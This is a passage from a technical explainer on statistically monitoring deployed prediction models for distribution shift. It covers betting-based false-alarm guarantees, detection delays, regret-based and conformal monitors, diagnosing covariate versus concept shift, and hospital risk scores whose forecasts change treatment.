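With $\alpha$ = 5%, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. Suppose many bettors play against a classifier whose error rate is within the tolerance, and each stops on reaching 20. Their average wealth cannot exceed the 1 they started with. At most 5% of them can therefore reach 20, since the wealth of a larger share would be enough to push the average above 1.

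The same game produces a confidence sequence. The statistician runs it for every possible value of $m$ and keeps the values for which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached $1/\alpha$.

### How long detection takes

Suppose an operator tolerates an error rate of 15% and sets $\alpha$ at 5%. A bettor who expects the error rate to be 25% should choose

$$\lambda = \frac{0.25 - 0.15}{0.15 \times 0.85} \approx 0.78.$$

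Each error then multiplies the wealth by 1.67, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.88. After 100 outcomes with 25 errors, the wealth is about 29, which is enough for an alarm. With 20 errors it is 1.2, and with 15 it is 0.05.

This is the best constant bet because it maximises the average growth of the logarithm of the wealth. If the true error rate is $p$, that growth per outcome is

$$D = p\log\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-m},$$

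which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. The wealth has to grow by $\log(1/\alpha)$, about 3.0, so the average detection delay is roughly $\log(1/\alpha)/D$. For a true error rate of 25%, $D$ is 0.0338 and the delay is about 90 outcomes. For 20%, $D$ is 0.0090 and the delay is about 330. Halving the excess error almost quadruples the delay, and Shekhar and Ramdas found the same inverse-square pattern in simulations of several kinds of change. Individual delays vary widely. At a true error rate of 25%, their standard deviation is about 75 outcomes.

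These figures are for a bettor who guessed the new error rate correctly. The next table gives the average delay when the guess may be wrong.

| True error rate | Bet chosen for 20% | Bet chosen for 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 330 outcomes | 1,470 outcomes |
| 25% | 110 outcomes | 90 outcomes |

Betting too little delays the alarm by a few outcomes, but betting too much can delay it far longer. If the true error rate is 19%, the bet chosen for a rate of 25% is so large that the wealth shrinks over time in a typical run and the alarm may never come, even though a few lucky runs keep the average wealth growing. An operator who wants to catch small increases should therefore bet cautiously or adjust the bet to the outcomes so far.

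Uncertainty about the original error rate also delays detection. The example treats 15% as a fixed limit. If the operator means "5 points worse than before" and estimated the original rate of 10% from a sample, the operator has to allow for error in that estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 held-out cases in their simulations, which gave a margin of about 2.5 points. With that margin and half of $\alpha$ reserved for the original estimate, the average delay rises from 90 to about 210 outcomes for an error rate of 25%, and from 330 to about 1,770 for 20%.

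The examples so far assume that the error rate is too high from the first outcome. If a classifier instead runs for 1,000 outcomes at exactly 15% before its error rate jumps to 25%, the bet chosen for 25% typically shrinks the bettor's wealth to about a tenth of a trillionth of its starting value before the jump. The bettor then has to win this back, so the alarm takes about 970 outcomes after the jump instead of 90. Starting a new bettor at every outcome solves this problem, because one of them always starts just after the jump.

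With so many bettors, however, a false alarm eventually becomes likely. The method now guarantees an average of at least $1/\alpha$ outcomes before a false alarm. An $\alpha$ of 5% would guarantee an average of only 20, so the operator needs a much smaller value. With $\alpha$ = 0.1%, the guaranteed average is 1,000 outcomes, and the detection delays become about 200 and 760.

Shekhar and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by the statistician Gary Lorden that, for small $\alpha$, no monitor with this guarantee can have a worst-case average delay much below $\log(1/\alpha)/D$. Their own monitor can be run without knowing the error rate after the shift, and its delay matches Lorden's limit up to logarithmic factors, though those factors can matter in practice. In one of their simulated runs, the mean of normally distributed data moved from 0 to 0.4, and the alarm came 464 observations later. Lorden's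 formula gives a delay of about 170 observations, even for an $\alpha$ of one in a million.

### Outcomes that arrive a month late

The delays above are measured in observed outcomes, which may arrive late. Suppose the classifier handles ten cases a day, each outcome arrives 30 days late, and the error rate jumps from 15% to 25%. The first 90 cases after the jump take nine days, but their outcomes aren't all in until about day 39, when the alarm comes. By then the classifier has handled 390 cases at the higher error rate and made about 39 more errors than it would have at 15%. For a jump to 20%, the alarm comes on about day 63.

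A higher volume of cases helps little. At 100 cases a day, the alarm for the larger jump sounds around day 31, after 3,100 cases and 310 extra errors. Almost all of that delay is the month-long wait for outcomes, which no statistical method can shorten unless it works without them. The operator could instead make the rule more cautious for a month after any known change, such as a new camera or a new group of customers.

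The false alarm guarantee still holds when outcomes arrive late, as long as the order in which they enter the calculation does not depend on whether they are good or bad. The lender with the 5% rule could easily break this condition. It learns about some defaults within a few months, but has to wait a full year to confirm that a borrower has not defaulted. If it entered each outcome on arrival, the first outcomes from any group of loans would nearly all be defaults, and the wealth would rise sharply even though nothing had changed. The lender should instead enter every outcome one year after the loan was made, even if the borrower defaulted earlier.

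### Shifts of unknown form

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove their guarantee for independent outcomes. Their method allows the error rate to drift, but in that case it monitors the average rate since deployment began, which can hide a recent increase. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 outcomes and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 500 outcomes to reach 15%.

Timans and colleagues monitor the current error rate instead. They test the assumption that, given everything observed so far, the expected loss on the next case never exceeds the tolerance. The outcomes do not have to be independent. The shift can be sudden or gradual, and it can affect inputs, outcomes or both. The method still needs a bounded loss and a steady supply of outcomes.

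Dropping independence also changes what counts as a false alarm. In the earlier example of weekly clusters of trading losses, the bank's long-run breach rate was exactly 1%, but after a breach on Monday, the chance of another on Tuesday was 100%. By the standard of Timans and colleagues, the bank's model violated a 1% limit, so an alarm would be correct, though supervisors who care about the long-run rate would call it false.

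Their bettor adapts to the data. With $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ as the mean and variance of past losses, the bet is

$$\lambda = \frac{\hat\mu - m}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - m)^2},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of $1/(2m)$. The bettor therefore stakes nothing while past losses average less than the tolerance, and the wealth does not drain away while the classifier performs well. In the example with a true error rate of 25%, this formula gives a bet of 0.51 once the estimates are accurate. The average delay at that bet is about 100 outcomes, close to the best possible 90.

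The researchers tested the method with a tolerated loss of 10% and a false alarm rate of 10%, in 50 trials per setting. In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of objects and animals had to flag pictures of house numbers as outliers, and the share of house numbers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. In a second, a network was trained to recognise land use from 11 years of satellite images and then received images from the next five years. The third used about 12,000 records from a naval gas turbine whose compressor was gradually wearing out, with a model trained only on data from the compressor's healthy state.

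In the first two experiments, comparing the average loss so far with the 10% limit raised alarms quickly, but too many were false. The betting monitors limited false alarms but took longer to detect violations. Among them, the wealth process described above had the shortest delays on the satellite images and followed the true error rate most closely in the outlier test. Conditions were favourable, since every outcome arrived immediately after its forecast.

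To react faster, the researchers also used only a window of recent outcomes, such as the last 50 steps or the last simulated year, which they acknowledge can increase false alarms. Ville's inequality still applies if the window only determines the size of the next bet, but it no longer covers the whole period of use if old rounds also drop out of the wealth.

### When a higher loss leaves the decision right

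Suppose a firm sends its parcels with carrier A for $10 each, while carrier B charges $12. If fuel costs push the prices to $13 and $15, the firm's loss rises by 30%, but A is still the right choice. If A stays at $10 and B cuts its price to $8, the firm's loss doesn't change, but the firm should switch to B. A monitor that tracks only the firm's loss would raise an alarm in the first case and miss the second.

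Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, raise this objection to the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. Their alternative, RADAR (Regret-based Assessment of Decision Adequacy and Risk), tests the regret of a decision, meaning its expected loss minus that of the best available alternative under current conditions:

$$\Delta = E[f(z_0; X, \theta)] - \min_{z} E[f(z; X, \theta)].$$

Here $z_0$ is the current decision, $X$ describes the conditions, and $f$ is the loss. The weights $\theta$ express the decision maker's priorities, such as how bad a shortage is compared with unsold stock. RADAR recommends a new decision if $\Delta$ is significantly above a tolerance.

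Regret is the right quantity to monitor if the alarm is used to decide whether to optimise again. It also works for deciding whether to be more cautious, but only if the alternatives include cautious ones. If both carriers start losing half the parcels, the regret of using A may be zero, but the firm should probably stop shipping. RADAR would detect this only if "do not ship" were among the options and the loss function included lost parcels.

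RADAR also has to infer the decision maker's trade-offs, because organisations rarely write them down. It uses inverse optimisation, which searches for the weights that make the existing decision as close to optimal as possible under the original conditions. For example, a shop that gives a product more shelf space than its average sales require probably minds shortages more than leftovers. RADAR then splits the recent data in half at random. It uses one half to find the best alternative under the inferred weights, and the other half to test whether that alternative has a lower loss. Without the split, the alternative would look better than it is, because it would be tested on the same data used to choose it.

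This inference assumes that the original decision was optimal, but often many different weights would make it so. Zheng and colleagues give an example with six possible decisions, in which 40.6% of all possible weightings would justify the one in force. When that decision's cost rose by 25%, its regret ranged from 0 to 0.088, depending on the weights. The tolerance was 0.005, so the test was inconclusive, and more data on current conditions would not have helped. When the cost rose by 95%, the regret was at least 0.084 for every weighting that would have justified the original decision, which is above the tolerance. The researchers suggest learning more about the decision maker's preferences, for instance from decisions made under other conditions, or raising the threshold and accepting that the test will miss more cases.

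### RADAR's results

In one experiment, images of clothing, footwear and accessories represented demand in a shop that had to divide its capacity among the three groups. A harmless shift replaced some kinds of clothing with others, which changed the images but not the best division. A harmful shift changed the best division but hardly affected the shop's actual loss. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which each test raised an alarm at the 5% level. The size of the shift runs from 0 to 1.

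| Shift | Size | RADAR | Change in average image | Any change in images | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.3 | 4% | 44% | 90% | 4% |
| Harmless | 0.9 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful | 0.3 | 14% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Harmful | 0.9 | 68% | 14% | 66% | 4% |

RADAR was the only test that often detected the harmful shift and usually did not flag the harmless one. It still missed the largest harmful shift in the table in about a third of runs. The test for any change in the images detected that shift about as often, but it also flagged nearly every harmless one. The test for a rise in loss, which the researchers based on the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, could not realistically detect the harmful shift, because the researchers had designed that shift to leave the loss almost unchanged.

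RADAR was also applied to police records from Atlanta, where the department groups 78 patrol areas into six zones. The city introduced one zone plan in December 2011 and replaced it in March 2019. On the assumption that the planners wanted to balance a mix of workload and response time across zones, RADAR inferred the proportions of the mix from the plan. It first raised an alarm in June 2016 and kept raising one at later checks. A conventional test for changes in the data raised an alarm at every check.

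The alarm came almost three years before the new plan, which reduced the workload imbalance by 43% and response times for urgent calls by 5.8%. An earlier study found that the variance of workload across zones rose by about 18% from 2016 to 2017. Zheng and colleagues see this rise as evidence that the alarm was an early warning, although Zhu co-wrote both studies. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one city. The existence of a better plan in 2019 does not prove that one existed in 2016, and nobody knows when the old plan became inadequate.

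For repeated checks, RADAR fixes the number of reviews in advance and divides its false alarm rate equally among them. This is again the cautious division that confidence sequences avoid, and the guarantee is only approximate for finite samples. But the method can avoid raising an alarm over a large but harmless change, and can keep raising alarms for as long as the decision is inadequate.

RADAR also assumes that a different decision would not change the conditions, because it compares the existing decision with alternatives under the same distribution of conditions. Its test cannot check this causal assumption. In Atlanta, the conditions included response times recorded under the old plan. Moving a patrol area to another zone could change which cars answer its calls and therefore how quickly they arrive. If so, the regret RADAR calculated from the old times could be too high or too low.

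## Finding out which assumption failed

When any of these monitors raises an alarm, it is still unclear which assumption failed and therefore which repair is right. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposed a monitor that adapts to mild covariate shifts, raises an alarm when it cannot adapt, and indicates the likely cause.

### Turning forecast errors into bets

WATCH first gives each outcome a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the outcome is given the forecast. For a numerical forecast, the score can be the absolute error. Suppose a model forecasts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its errors for nine past patients were 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1 days. It forecasts 4 days for a tenth patient, who stays 6.2, so that patient's score is 2.2.

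The conformal p-value is roughly the share of the ten scores that are at least as large as the new one. Two past scores are larger, so

$$p = \frac{2 + u}{10},$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads the new score's own tenth evenly. With $u$ = 0.5, the p-value is 0.25.

If all ten patients come independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The p-value is then uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of errors. (Statisticians call data exchangeable if every order is equally likely, which differs from the exchangeability of borrowers in the lender's case.) Many small p-values in a row suggest that the errors have grown, and many large ones suggest that they have shrunk.

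WATCH tests for such runs by betting. Each p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5),$$

where $\epsilon$ is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. A bet on small p-values turns a wealth of 1 into 1.25 if $p$ = 0.25, and into 0.6 if $p$ = 0.9. WATCH spreads the wealth over all three bets and keeps moving some of it between them.

If the p-values are independent and uniform, the wealth is a test martingale, called a conformal test martingale in this setting. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm at a wealth of 100 is then at most 1% over the whole period of use. No bet multiplies the wealth by more than 1.5, so the alarm can't go off before the 12th outcome.

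### Correcting for a change in the patients

This monitor reacts to any change in the scores, including an improvement. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, whose stays are easier to forecast, the errors shrink, and the bets on large p-values win and can raise an alarm. WATCH avoids such alarms by weighting each past score by the ratio of how common that patient's inputs are now to how common they were before.

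In the example, suppose the three largest past errors came from patients over 65, and that this group has grown from a third of patients to two thirds. Its members get a weight of 2 and everyone else gets 0.5. The new patient is over 65, so the weights add up to 3 × 2 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 = 11. The two larger errors contribute 4, which gives

$$p = \frac{4 + 2u}{11},$$

or 0.45 with $u$ = 0.5. The error of 2.2 days is ordinary for the new mix of patients, and a bet on small p-values now gains only about 5% instead of 25%. The wealth from such bets is a weighted conformal test martingale.

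The true weights are unknown, so WATCH estimates them from the predictions of a classifier trained to distinguish recent inputs from old ones. The monitor therefore jointly tests the assumptions that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and that the weights are right. In one synthetic test, WATCH raised an alarm when it estimated the weights with logistic regression, but adapted to the same shift when it used a neural network. A better estimator may therefore prevent some alarms.

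Unequal weights also make the correction less precise. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the error in the weighted distribution of scores shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, only if the average squared weight in the old data is finite. If patients over 65 went from 1% to 50% of all patients, each would have a weight of 50, and the average squared weight would be about 25. As a rough guide, 1,000 patients from the old data would then give about the same precision as 40 equally weighted patients.

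In an extreme shift, the new patient resembles almost nobody in the old data and gets nearly all the weight. The p-value is then close to the random number $u$, and the formula alone would never lead to an alarm. WATCH therefore sets $u$ to 0 whenever the model's prediction interval, the range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, is wide enough to cover every possible outcome. This deliberately makes the p-values too small. With only nine past patients, the rule already applies in the example, and WATCH would use a p-value of 0.36. An alarm under this rule means that the old data are no guide to the new cases, and it can occur even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

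### Reading two alarms together

A second monitor tracks only the inputs. It scores each new input by its distance from its nearest neighbours among earlier inputs. When the monitor's wealth crosses a threshold, WATCH begins to estimate weights. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the diagnosis with simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using age as the only input.

| Simulated change | Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Diagnosis |
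|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, whom the training data cover well | Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, corrected |
| Patients much older than those in the training data | Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too large to correct |
| A new microbial strain, especially severe in children | No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

Real sepsis models also lose accuracy over time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a model built on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 was less accurate for patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed about one more case of sepsis and gave seven more false positives.

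The weakest step in the diagnosis is inferring that the inputs are unchanged because the input monitor has raised no alarm. The monitor may not yet have detected a change in one input out of a hundred, in which case WATCH would misdiagnose a covariate shift as a concept shift. The 1% limit on false alarms does not limit how often such wrong diagnoses occur.

### Delays and false alarms on real data

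The researchers tested WATCH on three real datasets: a US survey of medical spending (33,005 records), bike rentals (17,379) and the properties of superconductors (21,263). They created concept shifts by altering the outcomes for certain inputs, and compared WATCH with the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which here tracked how often outcomes fell outside the prediction intervals. The table gives the average detection delay, counted in outcomes, over 200 runs. The first pair of columns is for a false alarm rate of 1% over the whole period, and the second is for an average of 20,000 outcomes before a false alarm.

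| Data | WATCH, 1% | Loss test, 1% | WATCH, 20,000 | Loss test, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but its advantage nearly disappeared on two of the three datasets under the other guarantee. It still needed far less computing time, taking under a second on the medical data compared with 82 seconds. The unweighted conformal monitor detected changes about as fast as WATCH on all three datasets, so the detection speed comes from betting on ranks and not from the weights.

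The shift in these tests came after only 100 outcomes, but a deployed model can easily run for thousands before anything changes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that the median detection delay of a related conformal monitor grew roughly ninefold when 4,000 outcomes preceded the shift. That monitor uses a different betting strategy, so the figure may not apply to WATCH.

The weights can prevent a false alarm when a shift is harmless. In another test on the medical data, the researchers made younger and more educated people more common after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The prediction intervals then contained the true outcome more often than before, but the unweighted monitor still raised an alarm. WATCH, which uses the weights, narrowed the intervals and raised no alarm.

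On mildly corrupted images of handwritten digits, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the unweighted monitor. On photographs, the averages were 12.2 and 34.3. However, the researchers had mixed some corrupted images into the validation data to help estimate the weights, which an operator could not do for an unexpected shift.

### The assumption that earlier versions left out

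The first four versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data if the weights are exactly right. The researchers found that this is false while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review their theory. The fifth version adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which requires that the next observation not depend on the order of the past observations, given the unordered collection, or "bag", of them.

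Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third repeats the second. If they are equal, the third is another fair coin flip. The third therefore depends on the order of the first two, so bag sufficiency fails. Each p-value taken alone is still uniform, but when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who then bets that the third will be small gains 8.3% on average, although nothing has shifted, and Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

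WATCH's main test meets the condition automatically because it assumes that observations are independent, but hospital patients may not be. If an infection spreads between patients, recent cases predict the next one better than older cases do, and this dependence could set off an alarm that the diagnosis has no label for.

The paper also acknowledges a gap in the false alarm guarantee for its practical algorithm. Once WATCH starts to use weights, it compares every new case with the same fixed set of past scores. If those scores happen to be unusually small, every later case looks odd and the wealth can grow without any shift. The guarantee therefore holds only if the past scores match their true distribution, and only an unlimited sample would match it exactly. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proposes a fix for unweighted monitors by modelling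 the dependence that reusing a sample creates. Adding each new case to the comparison set can hide a shift, because scores from after the shift make later ones look normal.

### When both shifts happen together

WATCH has no diagnosis for a covariate shift and a concept shift that occur together. Suppose the risk of sepsis is 5% for patients under 65 and 20% for older patients, and the model forecasts both correctly. The older group then grows from 20% of patients to 50%, while a new strain doubles the younger group's risk to 10%. The model's average forecast rises from 8% to 12.5%, but 15% of patients develop sepsis.

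With enough outcomes, both monitors raise an alarm, and the rule gives the wrong diagnosis, a covariate shift too large to correct. The weights are 0.625 and 2.5, which are moderate and correct the age mix. A hospital that followed the diagnosis would collect data on older patients, for whom the model is still right. Comparing forecasts with outcomes within each age group would reveal the mistake.

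Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measures the two shifts separately. Let $Z$ indicate whether a case comes from the old or the recent data. The information that a case carries about $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X).$$

The first part measures the change in the inputs, and the second is zero if the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. When Oda applied this method to INSECTS, a benchmark with five documented changes, every change involved both kinds of shift. Mixed shifts may therefore be common, but one benchmark is not enough to establish that.

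A large change in the inputs also limits how much change in the relation the split can show, because the total cannot exceed $\ln 2$ when there are equal amounts of old and recent data. If the first part exceeds 90% of $\ln 2$, Oda's monitor reports that the two periods are not comparable. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) formalizes the underlying problem, which is that a change in the relation is not well defined where the old and new inputs do not overlap. For example, if the old data contain nobody over 90, no test can establish whether the risk at that age has changed.

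Even with overlap, the separation requires further assumptions, for instance that risk varies smoothly with the inputs. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that, for continuous inputs, a test that controls false alarms without any restriction on the distributions is no more likely to detect a real change in the relation than to raise a false alarm. No two patients have exactly the same laboratory values, so small differences in their inputs could always explain a difference in their outcomes. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proposes a sequential test of the relation that controls false alarms over time, but its power to detect a change also depends on such assumptions.

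Oda also re-implemented WATCH and compared the two monitors on simulated streams. WATCH correctly diagnosed every shift it detected, and it found abrupt rule changes after 34 to 51 cases, while Oda's monitor took 500 to 1,650 cases to detect shifts across the benchmark. But with its threshold set to avoid false alarms, WATCH missed three of five subtler concept shifts, and at every threshold tried it raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams. Oda's monitor had no misses or false alarms. These results come from one author's benchmark and code, and the benchmark did not include streams with more than one kind of shift.

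### An input that nobody recorded

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, and the model's inputs do not include whether a patient takes them. These patients' risk of sepsis is 24%, and everyone else's is 4%, so the average is 6%. The hospital then opens a transplant unit, and the share taking these drugs rises to 30%. If the recorded inputs look the same as before, the average risk for those inputs rises to 10%.

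WATCH would classify this as a concept shift, which is correct by definition because the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome has changed. But the drugs are no more dangerous than before. If the model had used the patients' medication as an input, this would have been a mild covariate shift with weights of 0.78 and 3. Retraining on the same inputs would correct the average risk only until the share changed again, whereas adding medication as an input would fix the model for any share.

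The transplant unit could also change the recorded inputs, such as age and blood tests. *When Shift Happens* (2025) shows that a shift in one unobserved variable can cause both covariate shift and concept shift at once. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) similarly shows that, in a model where a hidden variable affects both inputs and outcomes, a shift in that variable's distribution changes the best linear forecast. In such cases, both of WATCH's monitors could raise an alarm, and the hospital would again look for the fault in the wrong place.

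### Tracing a shift through the pipeline

Statistical tests on inputs and outcomes cannot establish whether the world changed or somebody's software did. Leest and colleagues propose causal system maps for this purpose. Their example is a company that forecasts which customers will leave, decides whom to contact, and ranks promotions for them. When the rankings shift, an investigator works through three kinds of diagram:

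1. The system view shows only what each team passes on, such as customer data, forecasts and decisions about whom to contact. It identifies the team responsible. A new contact policy, for example, may have exposed the ranking model to different customers.
2. The subsystem view shows each processing step within that team's software, along with conditions such as the model version and the age of the data. It locates the faulty component.
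3. The environment view shows causes in the outside world, such as a decline in service quality. The investigator turns to it if the shift was already present in the data that entered the pipeline.

At each stage, an algorithm looks for the variable that changed by more than its causes explain. One option is to compute Shapley values, which average each mechanism's effect over every possible order of replacing the old mechanisms with the new ones. In the mixed sepsis example, the rate rose from 8% to 15%. The new age mix adds 4.5 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 3.75. The new strain adds 4 points if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, an average of 3.25. The hospital learns that both changes mattered, which WATCH's rule could not show.

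A map can include causes that the model does not use, so it could point to the transplant unit, but only if somebody had included the unit on the map. Otherwise the procedure ends in "cannot determine". Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the method in experiments. It also requires records linking each decision to the data behind it, which current tools rarely provide.

The way outcomes are recorded can also change. When one language model grades another's answers, a rise in failures may come from a change in the grader. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a separate sequential test on a set of anchor items, meant to detect such changes.

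### What each diagnosis justifies

If only the input monitor raises an alarm, the operator should first check that outcomes from the new cases have arrived, since late outcomes delay the outcome alarm but not the input alarm. If they have, the operator can usually keep the model and adjust its prediction intervals. In Oda's simulated covariate shift, retraining on 2,000 labelled cases raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

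An outcome alarm without an input alarm justifies greater caution immediately. It justifies retraining only after somebody has ruled out a pipeline fault, a new outcome definition and a missing input. Retraining raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% in one of Oda's simulated concept shifts and from 60.4% to 86.2% in the other. If the pipeline is at fault, for example because a laboratory has started to report a blood test in new units, the hospital should instead convert the values and recompute the affected forecasts. A model retrained on a mixture of units would go wrong again once the laboratory corrected its reports.

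When both monitors raise an alarm, the operator should handle the unfamiliar cases with a fallback rule, such as review by a clinician, and collect their outcomes. The operator should also check the familiar cases, because a concept shift among them produces the same pair of alarms.

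## Hospital risk scores that change the treatment they forecast

Forecasts in a hospital usually affect the patient, because clinicians use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and a treatment that works prevents the forecast outcome. The sepsis examples so far were based on the assumption that forecasts have no such effect.

Suppose a score gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, if they receive only standard care. Doctors give half of them early antibiotics, which halve the risk. The table shows what the hospital observes if the score is right, and what it observes if the risk under standard care has risen to 40% but the score is still 30%.

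| True risk under standard care | Cases among 500 untreated | Cases among 500 treated | Observed rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 75 | 22.5% | 30% |
| 40% | 200 | 100 | 30% | 30% |

In the first row, the score is correct but appears to overpredict by 7.5 points, more than five standard errors. In the second row, the score underestimates every patient's risk by a quarter, yet the observed rate matches the forecast exactly. A monitor that compares forecast and observed rates would therefore flag the correct score and miss the one that underestimates risk.

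A forecast is performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, trace the term to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that are meant to bring about action. Some forecasts make themselves come true, as when traders adopt a pricing formula and prices move towards it. A hospital alert is meant to prevent the outcome it forecasts, so a large gap between forecast and outcome can be a sign of success.

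The hospital might try to allow for the treatment by comparing new outcomes with last year's 22.5% instead of with the forecast. This works only while doctors keep treating the same share of patients. If they come to trust the score and treat 80%, the rate falls to 18% although nothing is wrong. If the underlying risk rises to 40% and doctors respond by treating 87.5%, the rate stays at 22.5% and the comparison misses the rise.

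Retraining the score on these data would be worse than leaving it unchanged. A model fitted to all 1,000 patients in the first row estimates their risk at 22.5%. If doctors treat only patients with a risk of 25% or more, they stop treating this group, and cases rise from 225 to 300. Boeken and colleagues simulated this sequence. Their first model flagged high-risk people, who then received an effective treatment. A second model, trained on the results, underestimated those people's risk, and the average outcome got worse again.

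### Monitoring only the untreated

The obvious fix is to leave the treated patients out of the comparison. The score in the example forecasts outcomes under standard care, which is what the 500 untreated patients received. Their rate is 30% in the first row and 40% in the second, so the comparison gives the right answer in both.

In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked out when this repair is valid. They were motivated by TREWS, an early-warning system that estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care. Earlier studies found that TREWS reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics, and that clinicians' use of its alerts depended on their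 previous experience with them. The share of patients who stay untreated can therefore change over time for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy.

Monitoring a single overall figure for untreated patients doesn't work, because the figure changes with whom doctors treat, even when the forecasts stay right. Suppose 1,000 patients have a forecast risk of 10% without treatment, another 1,000 have a forecast risk of 30%, and both forecasts are right. If doctors treat half of the second group and none of the first, 16.7% of the untreated patients have the outcome. If they treat 90% of the second group instead, the figure falls to 11.8%, but the untreated rates within the two groups are still 10% and 30%. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor the calibration curve, which gives the observed rate at each level of forecast risk. In one of their simulations, a monitor of the overall misclassification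 rate raised far too many false alarms after clinicians' trust changed, while the calibration monitor kept false alarms within its limit.

### Two conditions, and how each can fail

Comparing patients with similar forecasts is still not enough if doctors choose which of those patients to treat. Feng and colleagues prove that a monitor can exclude treated patients if either of two conditions holds.

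The first is conditional exchangeability, as in the lender's case, but among patients with the same forecast $\hat f(X)$. Their outcome under standard care, $Y(0)$, must be unrelated to the treatment decision $A$:

$$Y(0) \perp A \mid \hat f(X).$$

This holds if doctors decide from the score alone, or from the score and things unrelated to the patient's risk, such as how busy the ward is.

Checking a risk score against the outcomes of untreated patients fails when doctors decide whom to treat using signs of risk that the score doesn't include. Suppose 1,000 patients have a forecast of 30%. Of these, 200 look grey and confused and have a risk of 70%, while the other 800 have a risk of 20%, so the average is still 30%. Doctors treat all 200 of the ill-looking patients and 300 of the others. The 500 untreated patients have an event rate of 20%, so a perfectly calibrated score appears to overpredict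 by 10 percentage points. If doctors had based treatment on something in the records, such as age, the hospital could fix this by checking calibration separately for each age group, but doctors don't usually record that a patient looked grey.

The second condition allows for hidden reasons of this kind, but requires the bias they cause to stay constant over time. For each forecast level $q$,

$$E[Y(0) \mid \hat f = q] - E[Y \mid \hat f = q, A = 0] = h(q),$$

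where the function $h$ does not change. In the example it is 10 points. The monitor then has to compare the untreated rate with its own earlier level of 20%. If the risk rises by 10 points for everybody, the untreated rate goes from 20% to 30% and the true average from 30% to 40%. The bias cancels out, and the monitor gets the size of the change right.

This condition can hold even if doctors' trust in the score varies. If doctors always treat patients who look ill and use the score only to choose among the rest, the untreated patients always come from the 800 ordinary ones. But the monitor has to measure the change in percentage points. On the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, the move from 20% to 30% is larger than the move from 30% to 40%, so the bias no longer cancels.

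Suppose doctors first decide from the score alone, and the untreated rate is 30%. They then lose confidence in the score and start treating patients who look ill, so the untreated rate drops to 20% and the monitor raises a false alarm. If the risk also rises by 10 points in the meantime, the untreated rate stays at 30% and the monitor misses the change.

Feng and colleagues simulated a milder version of this second failure, in which clinicians gave more weight to a hidden risk factor partway through. When the change in treatment coincided with the change in risk, the monitor's power (its probability of detecting the shift) dropped by 30%. They consider this coincidence unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model's performance declined. That seems too optimistic, since clinicians can notice that their patients are getting sicker without knowing anything about the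 model, and an epidemic can change both the patients and how they are treated in the same week.

### Why reweighting loses power as the model improves

Inverse-probability weighting is an older statistical method for correcting groups that treatment has made unrepresentative. It weights each untreated patient by one over their probability of staying untreated. A patient who had a 5% chance of going untreated counts as 20 people, representing themselves and 19 similar patients who got the drug. If the weights are correct, the weighted group resembles the whole population, so the hospital can use it to monitor overall measures such as the error rate.

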